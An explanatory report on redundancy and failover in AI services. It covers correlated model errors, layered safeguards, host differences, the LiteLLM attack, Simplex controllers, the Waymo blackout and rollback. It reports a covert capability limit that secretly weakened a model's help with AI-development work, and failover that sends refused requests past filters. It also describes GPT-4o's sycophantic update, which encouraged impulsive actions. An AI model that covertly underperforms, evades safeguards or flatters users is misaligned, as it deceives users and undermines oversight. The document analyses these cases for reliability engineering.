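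Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the programming language did not remove the shared errors.

Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs. Voting is good at overruling a single bad program, but it did much less about mistakes that several programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

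Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Voting achieved 43% of the improvement that would be possible if programs failed independently for groups of three programs, and 44% for groups of five. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are also the cases where a backup is most useful.

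Groups of five from a single model completely solved 94% of the problems, compared with 91% for mixed groups, probably because strong models supplied more of the single-model groups. Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but one study compared failed software tests and the other compared wrong options in a quiz. An operator would need to measure the overlap on its own tasks.

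Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between each pair of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. If the three models' errors have equal variance, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

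These correlations partly reflect how Spiro calculated the errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular false belief. The 0.77 correlation is therefore not a direct measure of shared bias. However, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that the models have more in common than people do.

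### How much depends on the baseline

Researchers use the term "monoculture" when many supposedly separate systems behave alike, like farms in a region that all grow the same variety of wheat. Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline for how much they should agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

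They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a statistical model from educational testing. The statistical model gives each language model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, then uses them to predict how often the language model will answer correctly. Any correlation beyond what these scores predict counts as monoculture. Once the baseline included difficulty, the measured correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs of language models it became slightly negative. The language models had seemed alike largely because they all did well on easy questions and badly on hard ones.

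But the analysis has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, even though these models probably share designs and training data. The analysis treated any question they all missed as hard. As the researchers added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models in the analysis make the same mistakes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

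For an operator deciding whether a second model will catch the first one's errors, the raw rate of joint errors matters more than the excess over a baseline. A patient who gets the same wrong advice from two models faces the same risk whether or not the question was hard. The cause of joint errors matters when choosing a remedy. Different training data may help if the models share a gap in their data, but another model probably won't help if the question is hard for any system.

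*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) mathematically separates two causes of model errors. Some errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random starting values of the weights, and training again on the same data can correct them. Other errors come from the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn about only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on that sample will have the same gap. If three models were each trained on a separate random sample of this size, the chance that all three had the gap would be about 5%.

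### When disagreement works as an alarm

Two models can be useful even when nobody knows which one is right, as long as the system can respond safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself after a short delay, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

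The same approach can work with AI models. Suppose a service sends every question to a main model and a checking model. Each is wrong 5% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The models disagree on 5.8% of questions, and the main model is wrong in 59% of those cases. When they agree, the main model is still wrong 1.7% of the time. Checking for disagreement catches about 68% of the main model's errors, compared with 98% if the errors were independent and the wrong answers random. An operator could reasonably send the disagreements to a person, but agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right.

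Comparison works best for failures whose causes the models don't share. The compiler fault that corrupted some of Claude's answers in 2025 would not have affected a model running on another company's software. The answers must also be easy to compare, such as numbers, multiple-choice options or program output. For free text, the operator needs another model as a judge, and the judge may make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model that graded others against its own answers marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

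### Layers of safety measures

Developers also rely on diversity when they combine several safety measures, an approach safety engineers call defence in depth. A company might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its answers and monitor how people use it, expecting each layer to stop some of what the others miss.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far the protection from multiple safety layers depends on the layers failing independently. If ten layers each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%, the same as with one layer. Even if just 1% of harmful requests get past all ten layers for a common reason, such as a disguise that none of them recognises, the total chance of failure is at least 1%, a hundred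 million times the independent figure.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Some train a model on human or AI judgements of its answers. In another, two models debate in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes the activity inside a model that is linked to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals.

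Dung and Mai examine which of seven general conditions could make each technique fail. One is a high "safety tax", meaning that a technique has such large drawbacks, usually reduced performance, that developers choose not to use it. Another is a sudden jump in a model's abilities beyond the level at which the technique works. Conditions like these can defeat several techniques that have little in common technically. Other weaknesses are more specific. For example, debate fails if judges are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes but also differ in useful ways. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

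They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail for different reasons, even if they are less reliable individually. The correlation formula, extended to layers with different failure rates, shows why. Suppose an existing layer fails 10% of the time. Adding another that also fails 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, gives a joint failure rate of 5.5%. Adding an independent layer that fails 30% of the time gives a joint rate of 3%. A filter made by retraining the model it guards could easily be the more correlated choice, since it starts from the same weights.

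Developers can't confirm by testing that models fail independently when the claimed joint failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this point about life-critical software. Testing a claim of one failure in ten billion would take tens of billions of trials. Attackers also make the average correlation a poor guide to the risk of joint failure, because they search for the inputs that get through every layer.

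Extra layers can even make a system less safe. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), considered proposals to add guards at American nuclear sites after the 11 September 2001 attacks and described three ways this could backfire. The first is common-mode error, where an added part causes the whole system to fail, as when a new guard works for the terrorists. The second is social shirking, where each guard takes less care because others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, where managers feel safer and take greater risks.

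Adding AI safeguards could create new risks in three ways. A new monitoring program that runs on every server can bring down the whole service, as OpenAI's telemetry program did in December 2024, and if it can read every conversation, it gives an intruder another way in. People reviewing a model's actions may approve them quickly because an automatic check has already passed them. A company that believes its ten layers of safeguards are independent may release a more dangerous model than it would with only one layer.

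Sagan's argument doesn't show that extra protection is usually harmful. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that the argument calls for careful thought about the number of guards but does not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security force in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make added guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. The simulation took its mechanisms from Sagan, so it shows that they could have these effects but not how common they are at real sites. AI developers can get more direct evidence about their safeguards by running the same difficult attacks against all the layers and measuring the fraction that get through every one. If that fraction is well above the product of the layers' separate failure rates,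 the layers have a weakness in common, and another layer of the same kind will do little to fix it.

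## What can stand in for a model that has failed?

The 13-minute calculation assumed that the standby could do the failed part's job. An operator that has lost a model can replace it with the same weights on other machines, a different model, a simpler program or a person. Each preserves only part of the original service.

### The same weights on other machines

Copies of the weights are the closest replacement, but they don't always produce the same text. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. One common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps only about eight significant binary digits, and between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. The other common 16-bit format, fp16, gives 258 in either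 order because it uses more of its bits for precision, but it can't represent anything above 65,504. Chips often add in more precise formats than these, which reduces the discrepancies but doesn't eliminate them.

The batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The chip splits a long sum into parts, adds them up at the same time and combines the totals, and the software may choose a different split when more requests share the batch. One user's answer can therefore depend on what other people are sending at that moment, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. The effect is usually too small to notice. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), it matters when two tokens have almost the same probability, because a tiny change can then put the other token first. Every later token builds on that choice. *Same Probe,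 Different Numbers* (2026) credits He and the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this dependence on the batch as the main reason models vary even when the software always picks the most probable token. They also published code that removes the dependence but somewhat reduces performance.

Rounding can change an answer without making it worse on average. Larger differences come from how each host sets up the model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the official weights of several open models on its own machines and compares each commercial host with that reference on tool calling, difficult science questions and recall from long documents. In August 2026, some hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-calling test, against 37% for the reference, because hosts convert the model's output into tool calls in different ways. Some hosts of GLM-5.2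 limited output length so much that they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and the strictest hosts got at most half the reference score on the science questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts of the same model. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference (chance can push a score above 100%). The table shows six of the 15, with the share of requests that ended in an error, a rate limit or a time-out.

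| Host | Accuracy, as a share of the reference | Requests that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | 3.4% |
| Crusoe | 100% | 0.0% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 31.6% |
| Groq | 90% | 4.7% |
| Together AI | 81% | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 78% | 0.0% |

Suppose an operator uses DeepInfra and sets its software to switch hosts when too many requests fail. If the standby is Google Vertex, the failures stop but accuracy drops by a fifth. The switch may still be worthwhile, since a failed request gives the user nothing, but the operator's monitors would show only the drop in failures. Crusoe would have been a better standby in both reliability and accuracy.

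An operator also needs to repeat such comparisons, because a host's performance can change. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that soon after the model's release in August 2025, Amazon Bedrock trailed the best hosts by 6.3 points on one science test and about 10 points on a mathematics competition. Bedrock now matches the reference.

Hosts differ in less visible ways too. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025, using data from a routing service that several of them work for. Hosts of the same model accepted inputs of different lengths, so a contract that the main host accepts may be too long for the standby. Some hosts reported failures with status code 200, which means success, and sent an empty reply or an error message instead of an answer. A circuit breaker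 that counts error codes would not open in response to these failures.

### A different model

Another model may not share the first one's faults, but it may also behave differently with the prompts, tool-call software and filters that engineers built for the first one. It may refuse medical questions that the first model answered, or answer requests that the first model would have refused. The request format also limits which hosts can supply a stand-in. Li and colleagues found that an average of 12.2 of the 18 hosts they tested offered a given model through OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 through Anthropic's.

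Switching models mid-conversation adds a further problem, because the new model has to continue from answers it didn't write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect with nine models, all now superseded. One model wrote every answer in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. The researchers compared the resulting score with the second model's score when it had written every answer itself. They used 200 conversations from each of two tests. CoQA asks a series of questions about a passage, and Multi-IF adds instructions at each of three turns, such as a length limit or a required word, and checks whether the model has followed them all.

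Of the 72 possible switches, 16 significantly changed the CoQA score and 18 significantly changed the Multi-IF score. Chance alone would produce about four in each test. The direction of the switch mattered. On Multi-IF, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often when it took over from GPT-5-nano, but GPT-5-nano succeeded 9.6 points more often when it took over from Claude Haiku. The largest gain was 13.1 points, when GPT-5-nano followed Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such gains arise partly because a stronger model had already handled the first two turns.

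The CoQA results are more worrying for failover. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.5 points lower when it took over from GPT-5-nano than when it continued from its own earlier answers, even though the passage containing the answers was still in the conversation. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the new model sometimes stays consistent with the earlier answers instead of going back to the passage. If an operator replaces a model because it has been giving wrong answers, the stand-in may therefore build on those answers. Restarting the conversation would avoid this, but the user would then see the service contradict itself.

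The researchers also found that a simple sum predicts most of the effect of switching from model A to model B:

Change ≈ μ + α(A) + β(B)

Here μ is the average change over all switches, α(A) measures how A's answers affect whichever model follows, and β(B) measures how B copes with other models' answers. The sum accounts for 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF, so an operator could use it to choose which pairs to test most thoroughly. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a standby before relying on it, and watching the first answer after every switch. They tested only one turn after the switch, so the results don't show whether the effect fades or grows.

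### The gateway that makes the switch

Many companies switch between providers with a gateway, a program that offers one interface to many models and forwards each request to one of them. If the gateway stops, the company loses access to all its providers at once, just as two regions fail together when they share a login system. The gateway also often holds the access keys for every provider, so an intruder who breaks into it can get them all.

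LiteLLM, an open-source library that many gateways use, had about 97 million downloads a month, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*. In March 2026 attackers obtained a token that let them publish new versions of the library. The security notice reproduced by Openwall (2026) traces the leak to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions that stole passwords and keys, including cloud account credentials, from any machine that installed them. Comparitech reported an early estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials.

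According to Integrity360, the attackers published the second version at 10:52 UTC. Researchers at FutureSearch discovered it at 11:48, when a mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until their machine crashed. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used stolen accounts to close it. At 13:38 the staff of PyPI, the public library of Python software, blocked all downloads of LiteLLM. Without that mistake in the code, the copying of keys might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

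A second AI provider would have offered little protection, because the stolen credentials could include its keys too. An affected company had to replace all the stolen credentials, which can interrupt the main service and the backup at the same time. According to the project's statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, users of LiteLLM's official ready-made package were not affected, because that package specifies fixed versions of its components and did not fetch the new release. A company can also keep a direct connection to one provider that bypasses the gateway and uses a key stored elsewhere.

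### Falling back to a weaker model on purpose

Operators usually want the stand-in to be as capable as possible, but Anthropic uses a less capable one for some requests to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a filter flags a request as potentially dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the service tells the user about the change. Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, argues that users are far better off with an answer from Opus than with a refusal, and says that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback.

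Users whom the filter flags by mistake still get most of the service under this arrangement, so Anthropic can make the filter more sensitive than it could if every flag meant a refusal. The purpose is to withhold the stronger model's help from dangerous requests, but harmless requests that are flagged lose that help too. Dangerous requests that the filter misses still go to the stronger model. For those it catches, the protection depends on the weaker model being unable or unwilling to give serious help with the harm in question.

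At launch, Anthropic treated requests about developing advanced language models differently. Willison (2026) pointed out a passage in the model's documentation describing measures that would limit Claude's effectiveness on such work, for example on building training systems, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days Anthropic apologised and, according to WinBuzzer (2026), said that these flagged requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Users can't distinguish a hidden limit from a silent model failure, so a researcher whose training code performs badly can't tell whether the idea was wrong, the model made a mistake or a safeguard weakened the answer.

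Ordinary failover can undo this kind of safeguard. If a customer's gateway treats a refusal or a fallback notice as an error and tries another provider, it sends the flagged request to a model that may have weaker filters. An operator can prevent this by recording why a request failed and switching providers only for technical failures.

### A simpler program

A stand-in can also do far less than the part it replaces, as long as it does the essential work reliably. Sha illustrates this with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and a small verified program checks that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.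 The final result is always correct, no matter who or what wrote the fast program.

Few tasks have such a complete check. Engineers can often work out whether a car will still be safe after carrying out a steering command, even though nobody can immediately tell whether the command is correct. Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, used this kind of safety check in the Simplex architecture, which he described in 2001. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the system and can be as complex as its designers like. A safe controller is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the system's state, switches to the safe controller if the advanced one's actions might lead to danger, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

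The decision module has to switch to the safe controller while the system is still inside the recovery region, the set of states from which that controller can bring the system to rest without breaking any limit on the way. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's 2001 paper, compares waiting until the edge of safety to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

Suppose a learned driving program steers a car towards a wall, and the safe controller does nothing but brake. The car travels at speed v, its brakes slow it by a, and the decision module checks it every T seconds. Between checks the driving program might accelerate by as much as b. The module leaves the driving program in charge only if the distance to the wall is at least

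vT + ½bT² + (v + bT)²/(2a)

The first two terms are the farthest the car can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s², a check every half second and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², the limit is 10.25 + 44.1, or about 54 metres. If the distance ahead is below the limit at any check, the brakes take over. The car always has enough room to stop, because the distance was not below the limit at the previous check.

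A limit of 40 metres would be too short, even though the car can stop in that distance from 20 metres a second. A car travelling at that speed 41 metres from the wall would pass the check, but half a second later it could be 30.75 metres away and moving at 21 metres a second. Even with full braking, it would then hit the wall at about 42 km/h.

The guarantee covers any driving program, including one an attacker has taken over, as long as the program can't interfere with the module or the brakes. But it holds only if the figures for the car and the road are accurate. If rain halves the braking force and the module doesn't account for this, a car that has just passed the 54-metre check could hit the wall at about 53 km/h.

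Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses methods that Boeing developed for the 747 and had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is meant to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha also had an economic reason for preferring one simple backup to several complex ones. In his model, a program of complexity C that developers build with effort E runs for a time t without failing with probability

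R = e^(−kCt/E)

where k is a constant. Suppose a complex program has a reliability of 90.5% by this formula. If the developers divide the same effort among three versions, each has a reliability of only 74.1%, and a majority vote among them reaches 83.3% even if they fail independently. A program one-tenth as complex that gets half the effort reaches 98%. The formula doesn't always favour a single complex program: if the same effort would make that program 99% reliable, dividing it among three versions gives 99.7%. The simple program still does better, but only because it does less.

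The same principle applies to machines that AI models control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't need to perform the same functions as the advanced one. A robot that follows spoken instructions could fall back to a program that can't interpret instructions and only lowers the robot's arm.

### Why text has no braking distance

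An AI agent that works through software tools is harder to protect than a car, but a version of Simplex can cover part of its work. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a filter that sits between an agent and its tools. Engineers describe the situation with a short list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent may write files or is inside a protected folder. They list the kinds of action and the states each could lead to, and define which states are unsafe. One action, a halt that passes control to a person, must always be available and safe.

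The filter then calculates the risk of reaching an unsafe state. With k steps left, the risk in state s is

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_(k−1)(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. Taking the maximum means assuming that the agent always chooses the most dangerous action it is allowed. If some permitted action has a 0.1% chance of destroying data each time, the risk over 50 steps is 4.9%, and a filter with a limit of 1% would have to forbid it in some situations. The probabilities come from records of past runs, and the method uses the worst values that are consistent with those records.

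With the filter in place, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs on a test file system. The calculation assumes nothing about the agent, so an operator can replace the model without redoing the calculation. The guarantee fails if an action can have an outcome that the engineers didn't list, or if the facts omit something that affects what happens next.

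No set of measurements predicts what a reader will do with an open-ended answer the way a car's speed and distance from an obstacle predict whether it can stop. The same paragraph about a drug dose can help a nurse and harm someone in despair. Engineers therefore can't mark out a region of safe conversations, or calculate how close a conversation is to its edge. A harmful answer also takes effect as soon as someone reads it, so there is no equivalent of the distance in which a car can still brake.

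There is no verified safe controller for conversation either. The nearest equivalents are a stored reply and a refusal, and even a refusal can do harm if the user needs urgent medical advice. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that manage cloud systems. A gate can strictly enforce the procedure for approving a change, but judgements about whether the change makes sense remain probabilistic. Sha's sorting design also works where software can check the whole result, such as a mathematical proof in a formal language. Elsewhere, an operator can verify the limits on what a model does with its tools, but not what it writes.

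### People

When Baheri and Wei's filter halts an agent, a person takes over. People can handle situations nobody listed in advance and ask what a user really wants, but they are slow. If a service receives a million requests a day and a person needs five minutes for each, handling 1% of them would take about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Human takeover therefore works only if few requests need it at the same time.

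On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while a spike in these requests created a backlog.

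Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The first lights failed at about noon, but the requests did not far exceed their normal level until about 5 pm. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they logged a need for outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion.

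The people handling the stopped cars were overloaded too. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city's records show 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came after Waymo suspended service. The agency warned that these records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

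A calculation with invented figures shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car sends a request after every 100 minutes of driving, the workers receive about eight a minute and are mostly idle. If a blackout makes each car send one after every ten minutes of driving, the workers can keep only 400 cars moving. The other 400 are stopped at any moment, and each request takes ten minutes to clear. The figures are invented because Waymo has not disclosed its own. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that the company declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars at a hearing in March 2026.

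The blackout caused a common-cause failure of the human standby. There were enough workers to help cars that ran into difficulty at different times, but not hundreds of cars with the same difficulty at once. Stopping to wait, which is safe for one car, is also dangerous when a fleet does it and blocks the streets. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

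Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can also tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they cross dark junctions without contacting anyone. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution, so the cars' own judgement now has to be good enough in a blackout.

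A human standby can also lose the skills needed to take over. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 Polish study of how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began to use AI regularly, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so differences between the patients in the two periods or other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign, not as proof that AI erodes skill.

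A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a somewhat different measure. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. That final share was not significantly different from the first after adjusting for differences between patients. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

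The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The doctors typically performed only 100 to 300 procedures with AI, and some of the less experienced ones did very few afterwards. For the experienced group, the range of plausible results includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies throughout. Staff who take over from a model only during rare outages would get far less practice, and neither study measured what happens to their skills.

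## Can a bad model version be withdrawn in time?

If a model starts to fail after an update, the best replacement is often the previous version, because users know it and the operator has had time to find its faults. Rollback is the standard remedy for bad software releases, but with AI models it can come too late. A bad version may reach millions of people before anyone recognises the problem, and by then the old version may be unavailable or unsafe to run.

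### What a version contains

People usually identify a version by the model's name, but an answer depends on more than the model's weights. A customer can "pin" a model by requesting an exact version instead of the latest. The table shows how little of the serving stack pinning holds constant. It draws on *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

| Part | What it does | Does a pinned name fix it? |
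| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message | No |
| Sampling code | Picks each token from the model's probabilities | No |
| Reasoning settings | Control how much the model works through a problem before it answers | Not fully |
| Filters | Block or redirect dangerous requests and answers | No |
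| Router | Sends each request to a server or model | No |
| Tools | Let the model search, run code or act in other software | No |
| Retrieval data | Supplies documents that the software adds to the prompt | No |

Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model name will not change and that any update will get a new name. It acknowledges that changes to the router, filters and sampling code occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Other names are aliases, which point to whichever version the provider currently chooses. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which it puts a different model behind the name.

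*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude 4.6 model tested on different dates under the same pinned name. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. Later, in the closest setup the researchers could recover, it did so in every run. One component of the bias they were studying had halved, while a related one had not changed, so a single summary score could have missed the drift.

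Other evidence is weaker. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but its attempt the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that the infrastructure had changed, but a model can also write different code on two attempts by chance. In the monitoring project described earlier, Chauvin and colleagues found no suspected changes on 19 of OpenAI's own endpoints but two across four endpoints on Microsoft's Azure. A customer's choice of host may therefore matter as much as the pinned name.

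A system prompt can also change while the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Outsiders can't check most of this. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined let them confirm that the system answering their requests was the one described in its safety report. The hosting company Replicate solves part of the problem by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from the contents, so a changed deployment gets a different label.

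To be able to roll back a model version, an operator needs a record of the weights, prompt and filters that ran together. If it restores only the old weights, they will run with the new prompt and filters, and that combination may be untested.

### Releasing a version gradually

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes shadow testing, which it calls traffic teeing, as one of several ways to try a new version on real traffic. Software copies live requests to the new version and discards its answers after engineers have compared them with the old version's. Users see only the old version's answers, so bad answers from the new one can't hurt them. But in a chat, the user's next message responds to the old model, so the test can't show how a conversation with the new one would develop. When testing an agent, engineers also have to simulate the new version's tools, or both versions might send the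 same email.

A canary release exposes some users to the new version's faults. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests receives 5% of traffic, so the error rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point. Most users are protected, but the rise is easy to overlook, so engineers need separate figures for each version. Google suggests starting with a small canary and watching for obvious signals, such as crashes, then enlarging it to study less obvious ones. A chat service should also keep each conversation on one version, because an answer from the canary influences what the user asks next.

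Blue-green deployment uses two complete copies of the system. One serves users while engineers install the new version on the other. They then switch the traffic to the new version, and can roll back by returning it to the old one. This is the fastest way to reverse a release, but it takes twice the machines. If all the traffic moves at once, engineers can only compare results before and after the switch, and a difference may come from the time of day or the start of a weekend rather than the new version.

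### A harm in one conversation in 100,000

A canary reveals crashes quickly, but rare harmful answers are much harder to find. Suppose a new version gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, and the canary handles 1 million conversations a day. That makes about ten cases a day. Many users won't recognise the advice as dangerous, so suppose the operator has a 5% chance of noticing each case. Over three days it will notice 1.5 cases on average, and the chance that it notices at least one is

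1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 78%

After three days, about 30 people will have received the advice. A six-day canary raises the operator's chance of noticing at least one case to 95%, but exposes about 60 people. If the operator has only a 1% chance of noticing each case, the chance of noticing at least one within three days falls to 26%.

The table compares a canary on 1% of the service with releasing the version to everyone at once, assuming the service handles 100 million conversations a day.

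| | Canary | Full release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful cases a day | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average time until the operator notices one | 2 days | 29 minutes |
| Average number of cases by then | 20 | 20 |
| Further cases if withdrawal takes a day | 10 | 1,000 |

The canary reduces the harm done while engineers investigate and withdraw the version, but not the harm done before the operator notices the first case. If each case has a 5% chance of being noticed, it takes 20 cases on average for the operator to notice one, however fast they arrive. The canary also leaves a 22% chance that nobody notices anything in three days, in which case the operator may release the version to everyone.

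Even a confirmed case may not show that the new version is worse than the old one. If the old version gives the same advice half as often, the operator would expect to notice 0.75 cases in an old-version group of the same size and 1.5 in the canary. One or two reports are too few to distinguish those rates. The operator has to decide beforehand whether a single serious case is enough to stop a release.

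### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The calculation assumes that a harmful answer looks bad to whoever notices it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made many answers more pleasing because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

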